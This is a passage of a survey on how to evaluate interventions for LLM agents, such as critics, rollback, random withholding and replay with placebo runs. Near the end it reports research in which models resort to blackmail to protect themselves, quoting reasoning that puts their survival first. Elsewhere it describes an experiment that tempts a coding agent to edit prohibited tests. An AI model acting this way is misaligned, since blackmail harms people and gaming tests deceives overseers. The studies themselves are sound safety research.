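The gains on ALFWorld are much less certain. Qwen's +2.8 has a one-sided p-value of 0.014, but it is the best of four variants. If 0.014 is the uncorrected value, the correction for multiple comparisons that Vasudev and colleagues describe would raise it to 0.056. They treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate. They also write that no intervention lowered success on ALFWorld, but their table shows small drops for GLM and MiniMax with some variants.

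### Predicting failure and predicting a response

The critic estimates how likely a run is to fail if nothing changes. A useful trigger also requires an estimate of how likely the run is to fail after the intervention. Suppose one task fails 99% of the time with or without a warning, and another fails 60% of the time without a warning and 30% with one. An accurate critic will rank the first task as riskier, even though a warning helps only with the second.

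A critic can also have a high AUROC because it recognises hard tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a critic that used only whether the task was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.81 for runs without the message. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests how well monitors separate successes from failures by the same model on the same task. Vasudev and colleagues measured their 0.94 on 1,372 samples, but these came from only 21 test tasks.

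They also tested whether the critic's timing mattered. Qwen solved 49% of HotPotQA questions when the software intervened at random moments, at the critic's usual rate. It solved 51% when the critic chose the moments and 57% without any intervention. The same critic setup had scored 54.7% in the main test, so the two-point difference between random and critic-chosen timing could easily be chance. These results therefore give no sign that the critic chose better moments than a random rule.

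In many of the HotPotQA runs that the critic harmed, the agent already had the right answer when the critic intervened. When asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen had the answer immediately. The critic intervened, so Qwen ran a search, which led to another intervention. Qwen used up its steps without submitting an answer. MiniMax failed to submit an answer in 3.3% of runs without the critic and 46.1% of runs with it.

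Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. On HotPotQA, allowing rollbacks only after step 5 brought Qwen's success rate to 53%, still below the 57% without a critic. On ALFWorld, restricting interventions to later steps removed the gain. Qwen solved 4.3% of tasks with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% without the critic.

The content of a message also matters. *RIPPLE* (2026) compared critiques inserted at the same point in a run. A specific critique raised recovery by 23.1 points and a generic one by 2.2, while a critique pointing in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. The standard warning from Vasudev and colleagues was generic, but more detailed feedback did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation based on the run so far, Qwen's success with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from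 36.7% to 24.7%.

### A threshold for intervening

Vasudev and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to use an intervention. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without it. Let r be the rescue rate, the share of those failures that become successes with the intervention, and d the harm rate, the share of successes that become failures. Rescues add p·r to the overall success rate, and harms subtract (1 − p)·d:

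change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The change is positive if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, so the intervention pays when

p > d/(r + d).

If the harm rate is four times the rescue rate, the intervention raises the overall success rate only when the agent would otherwise fail more than 80% of tasks.

They tried the rule in a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed about 89% of the time without the critic. The rescue rate was about 12% and the harm rate about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Since 89% exceeds 82%, the rule recommended intervening. Using the more precise baseline success rate of 10.7%, the formula gives

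0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = +4.7 percentage points,

which matches the gain from rollback in the pilot. The text also gives +4.7 as the gain from rollback in the full test of 202 tasks, but the table shows +2.1 with raw probabilities and +1.1 with adjusted ones. The text probably repeats the pilot's figure by mistake.

An evaluator can get the same answer by comparing the pilot's two success rates, because the failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when success went up in the pilot. The rule would be more useful if r and d stayed the same on tasks with a different failure rate, but they don't appear to have done so here. Qwen failed 94.2% of the tasks in the full test. At that rate, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's r and d, but rollback gained 1 or 2.

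The pilot was also too small to show that the intervention helped. Its rates are consistent with 16 rescues and 9 harms in 150 pairs of runs, three pairs for each of the 50 tasks. Even if all the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

### Rescues and harms that happen by chance

An agent's results vary between runs, so apparent rescues and harms occur even without an intervention. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, and an evaluator runs it twice on each task with no intervention. In the first set, 900 runs fail, and 90 of those tasks succeed the second time, which gives a rescue rate of 10%. The other 100 runs succeed, and 90 of those tasks fail the second time, which gives a harm rate of 90%.

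The threshold in this example is 0.90/(0.10 + 0.90), or 90%, which is also the agent's failure rate. The two are equal for any intervention that has no effect, even if some tasks are harder than others, because the expected numbers of rescues and harms are then equal. If each is a share k of all tasks, then r = k/p and d = k/(1 − p), so the threshold d/(r + d) equals p. In a pilot of such an intervention, the failure rate therefore falls just above or just below the threshold by chance.

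The pilot's rescue rate r and harm rate d therefore don't measure the critic's effect. If all the tasks had been equally hard, comparing two sets of runs without the critic would have given a rescue rate of about 11% and a harm rate of about 89% by chance. The pilot's rates were 12% and 56%. The ALFWorld tasks presumably vary in difficulty, which makes repeated runs agree more often and lowers both chance rates, but the pilot doesn't show by how much.

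A second untreated arm would show how often outcomes change by chance. Vasudev and colleagues ran their baselines more than once, so they could have compared these runs, but they don't report doing so. The closest evidence is two estimated gains for HotPotQA. The first is the gain from intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, which counts the runs that rollback rescues but not those it harms. The second is the gain from always choosing the better of two completed runs. If both runs were untreated, as the description suggests, the second gain counts the rescues that happen by chance.

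| Agent | Rescues with rollback, as a share of all tasks | Rescues from a second ordinary run, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0% | 11.0% |

Running the agent again would have rescued more tasks than rollback did. The figures for chance rescues are uncertain, since a separate exploratory analysis in the same paper puts the gain from taking the better of two runs at 5.3 points for Qwen and 5.6 for GLM. But even those figures suggest that many of rollback's rescues could have happened without it.

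A trial may also include an untreated arm that is labelled as a treatment. Vasudev and colleagues tested a silent version of the warning, which added no text, to see whether the wording was to blame. The warning version lets the agent's action go ahead as usual, so it is unclear what the silent version changes. If it changes nothing, Qwen's 52.0% with silent warnings and 57.0% in the baseline are two results for the same untreated agent. Qwen's loss of 2.3 points with the best variant would then be less than half the 5.0-point difference between two untreated sets.

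This objection doesn't affect the net difference (rescues minus harms), because chance rescues and chance harms cancel on average. With rollback, MiniMax had rescues on 4% of HotPotQA tasks and an overall loss of about 26 points, which implies harms on about 30% of tasks. Comparing two ordinary runs would show harms on about 11%, so at least for MiniMax, most of the harm was not due to chance.

The published counts of rescues and harms are less reliable than the success rates. For MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 rescues and 62 harms. These nearly cancel, which is inconsistent with success falling by more than 25 points on both benchmarks. Evaluators can catch such inconsistencies by checking that rescues minus harms, divided by the number of pairs, equals the change in the success rate. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports this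 net gain alongside separate rates for rescues and harms, because an intervention that repairs failures may also spoil successes.

A second untreated arm can also show which tasks benefit from the intervention. The evaluator runs every task once without the intervention and groups the tasks by result, then runs each task twice more, once with the intervention and once without. Suppose that, among tasks that failed the first time, 12% succeed with the intervention and 11% without it. The intervention then raises success on those tasks by 1 percentage point, whereas comparing the treated run with the first run would suggest a gain of 12 points. Comparing the two new runs is fair because the first result was settled before either of them began.

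### Telling agents to write more tests or fewer

A controlled trial can also test agent behaviors that seem to go with success. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their steps on validation solved more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined one form of validation, writing new test files, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

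In the logs, writing tests was not consistently associated with solving more tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them on 97.6%. But comparing one model's own runs can make tests look very valuable. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 277 of the 442 tasks on which it wrote tests (63%) and 23 of the other 58 (40%).

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell two models to write at least one new test file and two others not to write any. They compared the results with public logs of the same models using the original prompt.

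| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which the model changed its behaviour as asked | Tasks solved with original prompt | Tasks solved with new prompt | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
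| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

If writing tests had caused DeepSeek's whole 23-point gap, no longer writing them on about three-quarters of tasks would have lowered its success rate by about 17 points. The rate fell by 1.8 points, and the interval excludes a loss close to 17 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from other differences between the runs or tasks with tests and those without.

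The experiment doesn't show that testing is useless, because agents could still run a project's existing tests or check their code without creating a file, and the intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include losses of around 6 points. The new prompts did change token use considerably. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens when told to write tests, and Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens when told not to.

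Chen and colleagues caution that the prompts may not explain all of the differences. They ran each new prompt once per task, and some of the public logs came from a slightly different version of the scaffold or another route to the model. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because 27 rescues offset 27 harms, which they present as a change in which tasks the agent solves. But two runs with the original prompt would also have solved somewhat different tasks, and without a second set of original-prompt runs we can't tell how many of the 54 changes were due to chance.

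Sorting tasks by what the agent did can bring selection bias back into a trial. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it had 28 rescues and 49 harms, a net loss of 21. On the 54 tasks where it wrote no tests with either prompt, it had 11 rescues and 3 harms, a net gain of 8. DeepSeek had done unusually badly in its original runs without tests, so regression to the mean would predict some improvement in the second group. For the same reason, some decline was likely in the first group even if writing no tests had no effect.

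### Random withholding

An evaluator can test whether an intervention helps overall by randomly assigning whole runs to have it enabled or disabled. To measure its effect on triggered runs, the evaluator can use random withholding. Each time the trigger fires, the software randomly decides whether to intervene and logs the decision before acting on it.

Before random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance, because every run in both has met the trigger's condition and the agent has no information about which group it will be in. Random withholding therefore balances task difficulty across the groups, as well as mistakes and misunderstandings that the log doesn't record. Shadow mode gives the same comparison, but random withholding needs only one version of the system and works on live traffic.

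In the earlier example, half of all runs hit trouble, and a message raises success in those runs from 10% to 30%. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 meet the trigger condition. The software sends the message in about 250 of these, and 75 succeed. It withholds the message in the other 250 or so, and 25 succeed. The difference is 20 points, which is the true effect on triggered runs, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. As in shadow mode, the comparison includes runs in which a fault blocks the message.

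Withholding a useful intervention leads to worse results in the runs that don't receive it, and it may be unacceptable if the intervention prevents serious damage. A team can reduce this harm by withholding less often, but it then has fewer runs for comparison. If the software withheld the message in only 5% of triggered runs, the comparison group would contain about 25 runs, and the standard error would rise to about 6.4 points.

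### Showing agents notes on their failures

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used random withholding to study Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a note, called a reflection, about what went wrong in a failed attempt. The environment then resets, and the agent retries the task with its reflections in the prompt. In the experiment, a random draw before each new attempt decided whether the agent saw its reflections. The agent kept writing them after failures even when the software withheld them, so the draw affected only whether it could read them.

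The agent used GPT-4o mini and had up to six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks and up to five at each of 100 HotPotQA questions. Bai, Miao and colleagues withheld reflections with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. In separate runs, the agent always or never saw them. The first attempt was the same in every condition. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the last attempt.

| Benchmark | Never withheld | Withheld 25% of the time | Withheld 50% | Withheld 75% | Always withheld |
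|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 76.1% | 81.3% | 77.6% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| HotPotQA | 49.0% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |

On HotPotQA, success rose from 36% after the first attempt to 49% after the fifth when the agent always saw its reflections. It rose to 50% when the agent never saw them, so extra attempts alone could explain the gain. The difference between always and never showing reflections was −1 point, with a 95% interval from −5 to +3.

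On ALFWorld, withholding reflections 25% of the time gave the best final result, 6.7 points above always withholding them, but the interval runs from −2.2 to +15.7. Averaged over all six attempts, the advantage was 7.1 points (interval +0.9 to +13.3). This is some evidence that reflections help on ALFWorld, but it doesn't show that 25% is the best rate of withholding.

The draws allow a more direct comparison of success on the next attempt with and without the agent seeing its reflections. Bai, Miao and colleagues report success only by withholding rate, but use the individual draws to study repetition. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated the actions of an earlier failed attempt 10.9% of the time with reflections and 37.6% without them. On HotPotQA, the figures were 4.9% and 20.0%. Reflections clearly changed what the agent did. No exact repeat succeeded, but attempts with a new sequence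 of actions succeeded only 19.5% of the time on ALFWorld and 6.0% on HotPotQA.

They also point out that the agent solved different tasks at different withholding rates. Comparing just the two extremes on ALFWorld, the agent solved 15 tasks when it always saw its reflections but not when it never saw them, and 13 others when it never saw them but not when it always did. They interpret this as a trade-off between using lessons from past failures and exploring alternatives. Chance could produce much the same pattern, because the agent would also solve different tasks in two sets of attempts with identical rules. Repeating one condition would show how much of the difference is due to the reflections.

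A larger test used whole conditions instead of coin tosses to compare Reflexion with plain retries for three models on two web-task benchmarks. Reflexion did better in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark and worse in two. The clearest gain was 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on online shopping tasks, with an interval from +8 to +25.

### A coin toss at every step

A trigger may fire many times in one run. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies the micro-randomised trial, a design from mobile health research in which researchers randomise each prompt sent to a participant. In two of the paper's experiments, whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the software tosses a coin to decide whether to execute it directly or send it to a stronger model, which can approve the call, replace it or ask the user for more information.

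The effect of reviewing a call depends on what happens later in the run. An evaluator can estimate how much a review helps if the software keeps using coin tosses to decide which later calls are reviewed, or how much it helps if no later calls are reviewed. Because reviews are assigned by coin toss, the evaluator can estimate the first effect directly by comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls. The second is harder to estimate because few runs go without further reviews. If an agent makes ten more calls, the chance that none of them is reviewed is only 1 in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the second effect with a statistical model, and the result depends on the model's assumptions.

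The model was tested on customer-service tasks with GPT-5 nano as the agent. Data from 2,280 runs with random reviews were used to predict the benefit of nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. Each policy was then tested directly in 456 new runs. Both methods found a benefit from all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval.

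The design can also show where reviews help most. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls to a tool that converts dates into timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). The average gain across all calls involving time and calculations was only 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). The researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls, so a few intervals would probably exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. They recommend testing promising groups again in separate trials.

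Random assignment can also measure the effects of harmful interventions. In a third experiment, a coding agent that had failed some tests was randomly given either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. When the agent was passing at least 80% of the tests but not all of them, the message raised rule violations by 5.7 points (interval 2.3 to 9.2). When it was passing fewer than half, the increase was only 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2). The two groups can be compared because the number of passing tests was known before each random assignment.

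## Replaying a run from the same point with and without the change

To replay a run, the evaluator restores it to a saved point, lets the agent continue from there with and without the change, and compares the outcomes. Both continuations have the same history up to that point, including the same files and the same earlier mistakes, so only the change and chance can make them end differently. Random assignment makes runs with and without the change alike only on average.

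### How a replay works

The evaluator first restores everything that can affect the rest of the run, including the environment, the agent's context, and the state of any program still running. Software can do this by loading a saved snapshot or, if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way, by starting again and repeating the recorded actions.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, SymTrace, which restarts a group of cooperating agents and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the request matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the recorded response instead of making a new call; otherwise, it stops the replay. At the chosen point, SymTrace applies the change and sends all later calls to the live models and tools. Recorded responses restore only what the agents have seen, so the evaluator must reset databases and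 websites separately.

After checking the restored state, the evaluator runs several continuations with the change and several without it. In the earlier example of a message sent when a run hits trouble, comparison with fresh baseline runs made the message look harmful, because half of those runs never hit trouble. If the evaluator restores each run to the moment the trigger fired, every continuation starts in trouble. About 10% succeed without the message and 30% with it, which gives the correct effect of +20 points.

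Replay could also show whether reading a skill harms the agent, which the study of written skills left open. But it would miss any effect of having the search tool before the agent requests a skill, because both continuations share the same history.

The evaluator must also decide whether to change the environment or only what the agent has read about it. Suppose an agent deletes a file it needs and then sees an error message. Removing the error message while the file stays missing tests the effect of reading the message. To test the effect of the deletion, the evaluator must restore the run to a point before the file was deleted.

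Using more saved points usually improves the estimate more than running extra continuations from each. Suppose the true effect varies between points with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Suppose also that, at any one point, the difference between one continuation with the change and one without it has a standard deviation of 55 points because of chance. With n points and k continuations each way, the standard error of the average effect is

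√((30² + 55²/k) / n).

With 100 replay points, and five continuations from each with the change and five without, it is 3.9 points. Running ten times as many continuations from each replay point would reduce it to 3.1, but doubling the number of replay points would reduce it to 2.7.

### Refreshing outdated information

Xiao and colleagues used replay to test whether a refresh helps an agent that may be acting on outdated information. Their agent used Qwen3-14B to do household tasks in ALFWorld. About a quarter of the way through each run, they changed what the agent saw without changing the environment. In the main test, the agent saw the observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. They then continued the run with and without a refresh, which came either immediately or after one, two or four more actions.

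The main analysis used 93 tasks that the agent had solved without interference. An immediate refresh turned 6 of the 93 successes into failures when the observation was correct. When the observation was outdated, it raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +18.3. Refreshing one action later turned 15 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures when the observation was outdated, and turned 6 successes into failures when it was correct.

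Refreshing had a more favourable effect with outdated observations than with correct ones at every delay. The gap was 14.0 points for an immediate refresh and 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points after one, two and four actions. The interval around the immediate-refresh figure is more than 20 points wide, so these results don't show which delay is best.

Using only tasks that the agent had solved also means that a refresh can cause harms but not rescues when the observation is correct. The model's choices weren't random, so the continuation without a refresh always succeeds in that case. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 13 tasks the agent had failed, for a total of 106. Refreshing produced 2 rescues and 6 harms with correct observations, and 17 rescues and 10 harms with outdated ones. The gap was 10.4 points, with an interval from 0 to 20.8. In a separate set of 100 tasks, it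 was only 4.0 points (−5.0 to +14.0). A refresh probably helps more when information is outdated, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Xiao and colleagues tried two other interventions on 67 tasks to find out what produces the benefit. In one, they made the same query as a refresh but hid the result from the agent. In the other, they asked the agent to reconsider its plan without making a query. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

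| Intervention | Correct observation, no delay | Outdated observation, delay of four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Refresh with the result hidden | −6.0 | +10.4 |
| Request to replan | −14.9 | +1.5 |

With outdated observations, the full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the refresh with a hidden result rescued eight of them. The agent therefore didn't need the new information in most of these cases. On the 65 tasks where both versions could run, the full refresh did 3.1 points better, but the interval runs from −4.6 to +10.8.

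It isn't clear what did help. The extra query changes the agent's context even when the result is hidden. A small change in context can lead to a different plan, so some rescues may have come from the interruption itself. But the request to replan was also an interruption and gained little, which suggests that not every interruption works.

Xiao and colleagues then used the paired outcomes to train a router that refreshes only when it predicts enough benefit. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each with four kinds of observation: correct, one action out of date, two actions out of date, and missing. Over these 300 episodes, success rose from 70.33% without refreshes to 73.33% with the router. The 3.00-point gain (interval 0.67 to 5.67) came from 11 rescues and 2 harms. The router refreshed in 49 episodes, and success in those episodes rose by about 18 points.

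The overall gain depends on how often observations are wrong. The researchers corrupted the observation in three-quarters of the episodes, and the router raised success in those by 4 points on average. It never refreshed when the observation was correct. If only 10% of episodes had a corrupted observation, with the same mix of corruptions, the overall gain would be about 0.4 points.

The results also don't show that predicting the benefit of a refresh works better than detecting a bad observation. A simple detector that refreshed about as often as the router gained 2.0 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The 1.0-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

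### Why a replay needs a placebo

Failed runs sometimes succeed when repeated without help. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. When they restarted these runs without guidance, 6.90% succeeded within three attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

Agents can succeed on a second try without overcoming the original problem. In one task, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. It failed because it couldn't extract the weather records. On a rerun it still lacked the records but gave the accepted answer of 30%, acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns.

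Evaluators who replay only failures can mistake a harmful intervention for a helpful one. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs that each have an 80% chance of success, and adding a message lowers that chance to 70%. A team takes the 20 runs that failed without the message, restores them, and adds the message. About 14 now succeed, so the message seems to fix 70% of failures. But if the team had restored the same 20 runs and added nothing, about 16 would have succeeded.

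For comparison, the evaluator restores and continues a placebo run in the same way as the intervened run, but leaves out the content being tested. Success due to luck or to the restart itself is then equally likely in both groups.

### Scoring a diagnosis against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses placebo runs to test whether one model can repair another's failures. Worker agents did office tasks for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. When a worker failed, a second model, the diagnoser, read the whole log and chose one step and an action to replace it. The software restored the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checked that every response matched the original exactly. It then carried out the replacement action and let the same worker continue.

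The software did this five times with the replacement and five times with the worker's original action, which served as the placebo. The score for each failure is

(successes with the replacement − successes with the original action) / 5.

In one task, the worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because an email was missing or incomplete. Grok 4.7 rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five placebo runs, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of the five placebo runs, for a score of −60 points. Without the placebo runs, this change would have seemed to have no effect, rather than a harmful one.

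The placebo, which repeats the worker's own action, has to start from the same step as the replacement. Placebo runs succeeded 27.7% of the time when they started at a random step, but only about 4.5% of the time when they started at the steps Grok chose. This is probably because many random steps come before the mistake, so the worker gets another chance to avoid it.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 diagnosers on 62 failures. Grok had the highest score, at +51.3 points (interval +40 to +63), and the lowest was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models may still differ, since each score is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and one gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its effort.

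A high score shows that an action repairs the run, but not that the diagnoser has found where the failure began. Suppose a worker doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the worker read the policy at step 5 and correcting the refund at step 40 would both score well, but only the first corrects the original mistake.

### Explaining failures and preventing them

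In a second test, Canale and Soulis replayed recordings of 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones and asked models to supervise them as if they were in progress. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the worker proceed or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail.

GPT-6.1 Sol was good at explaining failures but was the weakest of the five supervisors at preventing them. It scored +45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards and +30.6 when it supervised the same runs, a difference of 14.5 points (interval 5 to 23). None of the three other models tested in both roles had a clear difference between its two scores.

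Sol's choice of interventions may explain part of the difference. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, Sol made the worker read something instead of redoing the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Sol also tended to intervene earlier, and a worker that reads the right document early in a run can still make the same mistake later.

These scores cover only failures that recurred consistently. For a failure to be included, the worker had to fail the task in at least two of three attempts. The software then restarted the failed run five times at its first irreversible action, and the run had to fail again at least four times. Of 124 ordinary failures, 78 met the first condition and 62 met both. The results therefore don't show how well models repair the other half, which recurred less consistently.

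Stable failures also leave more room for high scores. If a worker succeeds in 60% of placebo runs, even a perfect repair can add only 40 percentage points. But the researchers used new placebo runs for scoring, so regression to the mean from the original selection shouldn't inflate the scores.

The successful runs also had to be stable, succeeding in at least four of five restarts. Unnecessary interventions did almost no damage to them, but less stable runs may be easier to disrupt. Xiao and colleagues turned some successes into failures when they refreshed agents that already had correct observations.

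The successful and failed runs also came mostly from different workers. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures. A supervisor that recognised Qwen's style could have scored well by leaving those runs alone.

To check whether supervisors relied on style, Canale and Soulis added six successful runs by other workers to the test for four of the supervisors. Supervisors who relied on style should have intervened less often in Qwen's successes than in those of other workers, but they intervened more often, in 18% of Qwen's successes and 8% of the others. This makes reliance on style less likely, but each supervisor saw at most 13 successes by workers other than Qwen.

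### Testing suspected causes without a placebo

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to test explanations of why multi-agent systems failed. A language model read the log of a failed run and, for each attempt within it, proposed a mistake that might explain the failure. DoVer then restored the system to the suspected step, edited a message or plan to correct the mistake, and continued the run from there three times.

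Ma and colleagues counted an explanation as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edit but neither succeeded nor made enough progress. When agents didn't follow the edit, the test was usually inconclusive.

On 63 suspected mistakes from relatively easy tasks, DoVer validated 35%, refuted 24% and found 29% inconclusive. On two harder sets, it validated 15% and 16% and found 67% and 58% inconclusive. Some tests were inconclusive because the agents lacked the necessary tools. For example, one edit told an agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

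DoVer compared edited continuations with the original failed run, not with unedited continuations from the same point. Suppose unedited continuations succeed 30% of the time and an edit has no effect. DoVer will still validate the explanation about 22% of the time, because at least two of three continuations will succeed by chance. If unedited continuations succeed only 10% of the time, this happens in about 3% of tests. The validated share is therefore hard to interpret without a placebo.

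An explanation may be correct even when replay appears to refute it, because an evaluator can identify the right mistake but choose an edit that doesn't fix it. Replay tests the edit directly, but it tests the explanation only to the extent that the edit is a suitable fix.

Luan and colleagues made a better comparison when they tested targeted repairs in SymTrace. Their method looked for suspicious behaviour, restored the run to that point, and added an instruction suited to the problem. With one continuation per failure, it repaired 20.15% of the 536 failures. Intervening at a random point repaired 3.73%, so luck and the restart probably explain little of the benefit.

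But the targeted method differed from the random one in both where it intervened and what guidance it gave, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the two effects. Continuing from the suspicious point without the instruction would show how much the instruction contributed. The test also included only failed runs, so it could count failures that the intervention turned into successes but not successes that it would have turned into failures.

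If an intervention is a message, comparing it with a run without one doesn't separate the effect of the message's information from the effect of interrupting the agent. The security study *Beyond End-to-End Success* therefore runs the agent three times on each version of a task, with no message, with information aimed at a suspected obstacle, and with a placebo message that contains no useful guidance. The two messages have the same number of bytes and lines and arrive at the same point. The study compares them using McNemar's test to isolate the effect of the information.

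These security runs start from the beginning with the same random seed, not from a saved state, so the agent's actions may differ before the message arrives. An evaluator could combine the two designs by restoring one saved state and continuing from it with each message.

### Do a model's stated reasons affect its actions?

Replay can also test whether a sentence in a model's written reasoning influences its action or only indicates what the model was going to do anyway. *Thought Branches* builds on *Thought Anchors* (2025), which repeatedly regenerated a model's reasoning from the start of each sentence. The saved state is just the text so far, so no outside environment has to be restored.

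In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 examples of reasoning that led to blackmail. They cut each example off just before each sentence in turn and had the model continue from each cut 100 times.

After a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then compared the model's actions with and without it. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect, while sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger one.

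The researchers measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For self-preservation sentences, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were the only outcome of interest, a drop in the blackmail rate from 80% to 78% would give a value of about 0.001.

In these examples, the sentences about self-preservation seem to accompany blackmail rather than cause it. But the experiment tested only what the models wrote, and a threat described in the prompt could influence a model that never mentions it. The examples also came only from reasoning that ended in blackmail, so the results may not apply to sentences that led a model to decide against it.

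The source of the replacement text also mattered. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings chosen from the model's own possible continuations had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. Macar and colleagues argue that models tend to ignore text that doesn't fit their reasoning. The chosen sentences may also have differed in other ways, such as by starting a new plan as well as expressing doubt.

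An evaluator testing a warning should use the text that the software will actually send, even if the model would never have written it, because the aim is to learn how agents respond to that text.

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that models follow without mentioning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They then copied parts of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This suggests that the hint influenced the answer partly through the reasoning.

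Selection could account for some of this increase. The researchers chose examples in which the model gave the hinted answer, and reasoning that ends in an answer usually favours that answer by its later sentences, with or without a hint. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison.

### Checking the restored state

A restored state can look identical to the original but behave differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the agent with a simple program that followed a fixed plan, so no randomness could come from a language model. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states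 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots did not include the random number generator's position. The restored runs therefore started from a different point in the sequence than the original run had reached, and different tool calls failed. Restoring the generator's position removed all the differences, and so did rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded actions from the same seed.

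The error was visible only in a comparison with the original run or with a state rebuilt from the beginning. Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed it, because in each of the 24 states, all five copies had the same wrong position.

A restoration error like this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. If continuations with and without the change start from the same restored state, the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the change's effect in that state, though the original agent may have been in a different one. If the evaluator restores the two groups separately, a difference between their starting states can bias the result.

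In this experiment, the errors never changed the final outcome, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. An evaluator who checked only final success would have found no problem. An agent that responded to a failed call by changing its plan might have reached a different outcome, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test this.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that replay studies report how closely restored runs match the original when nothing has changed. Studies that need exact replay should compare the continuations step by step. Studies that compare success rates should show that restored and uninterrupted runs succeed at similar rates, within a margin chosen in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several earlier methods, including DoVer, and found none that reported a measured match rate of this kind.

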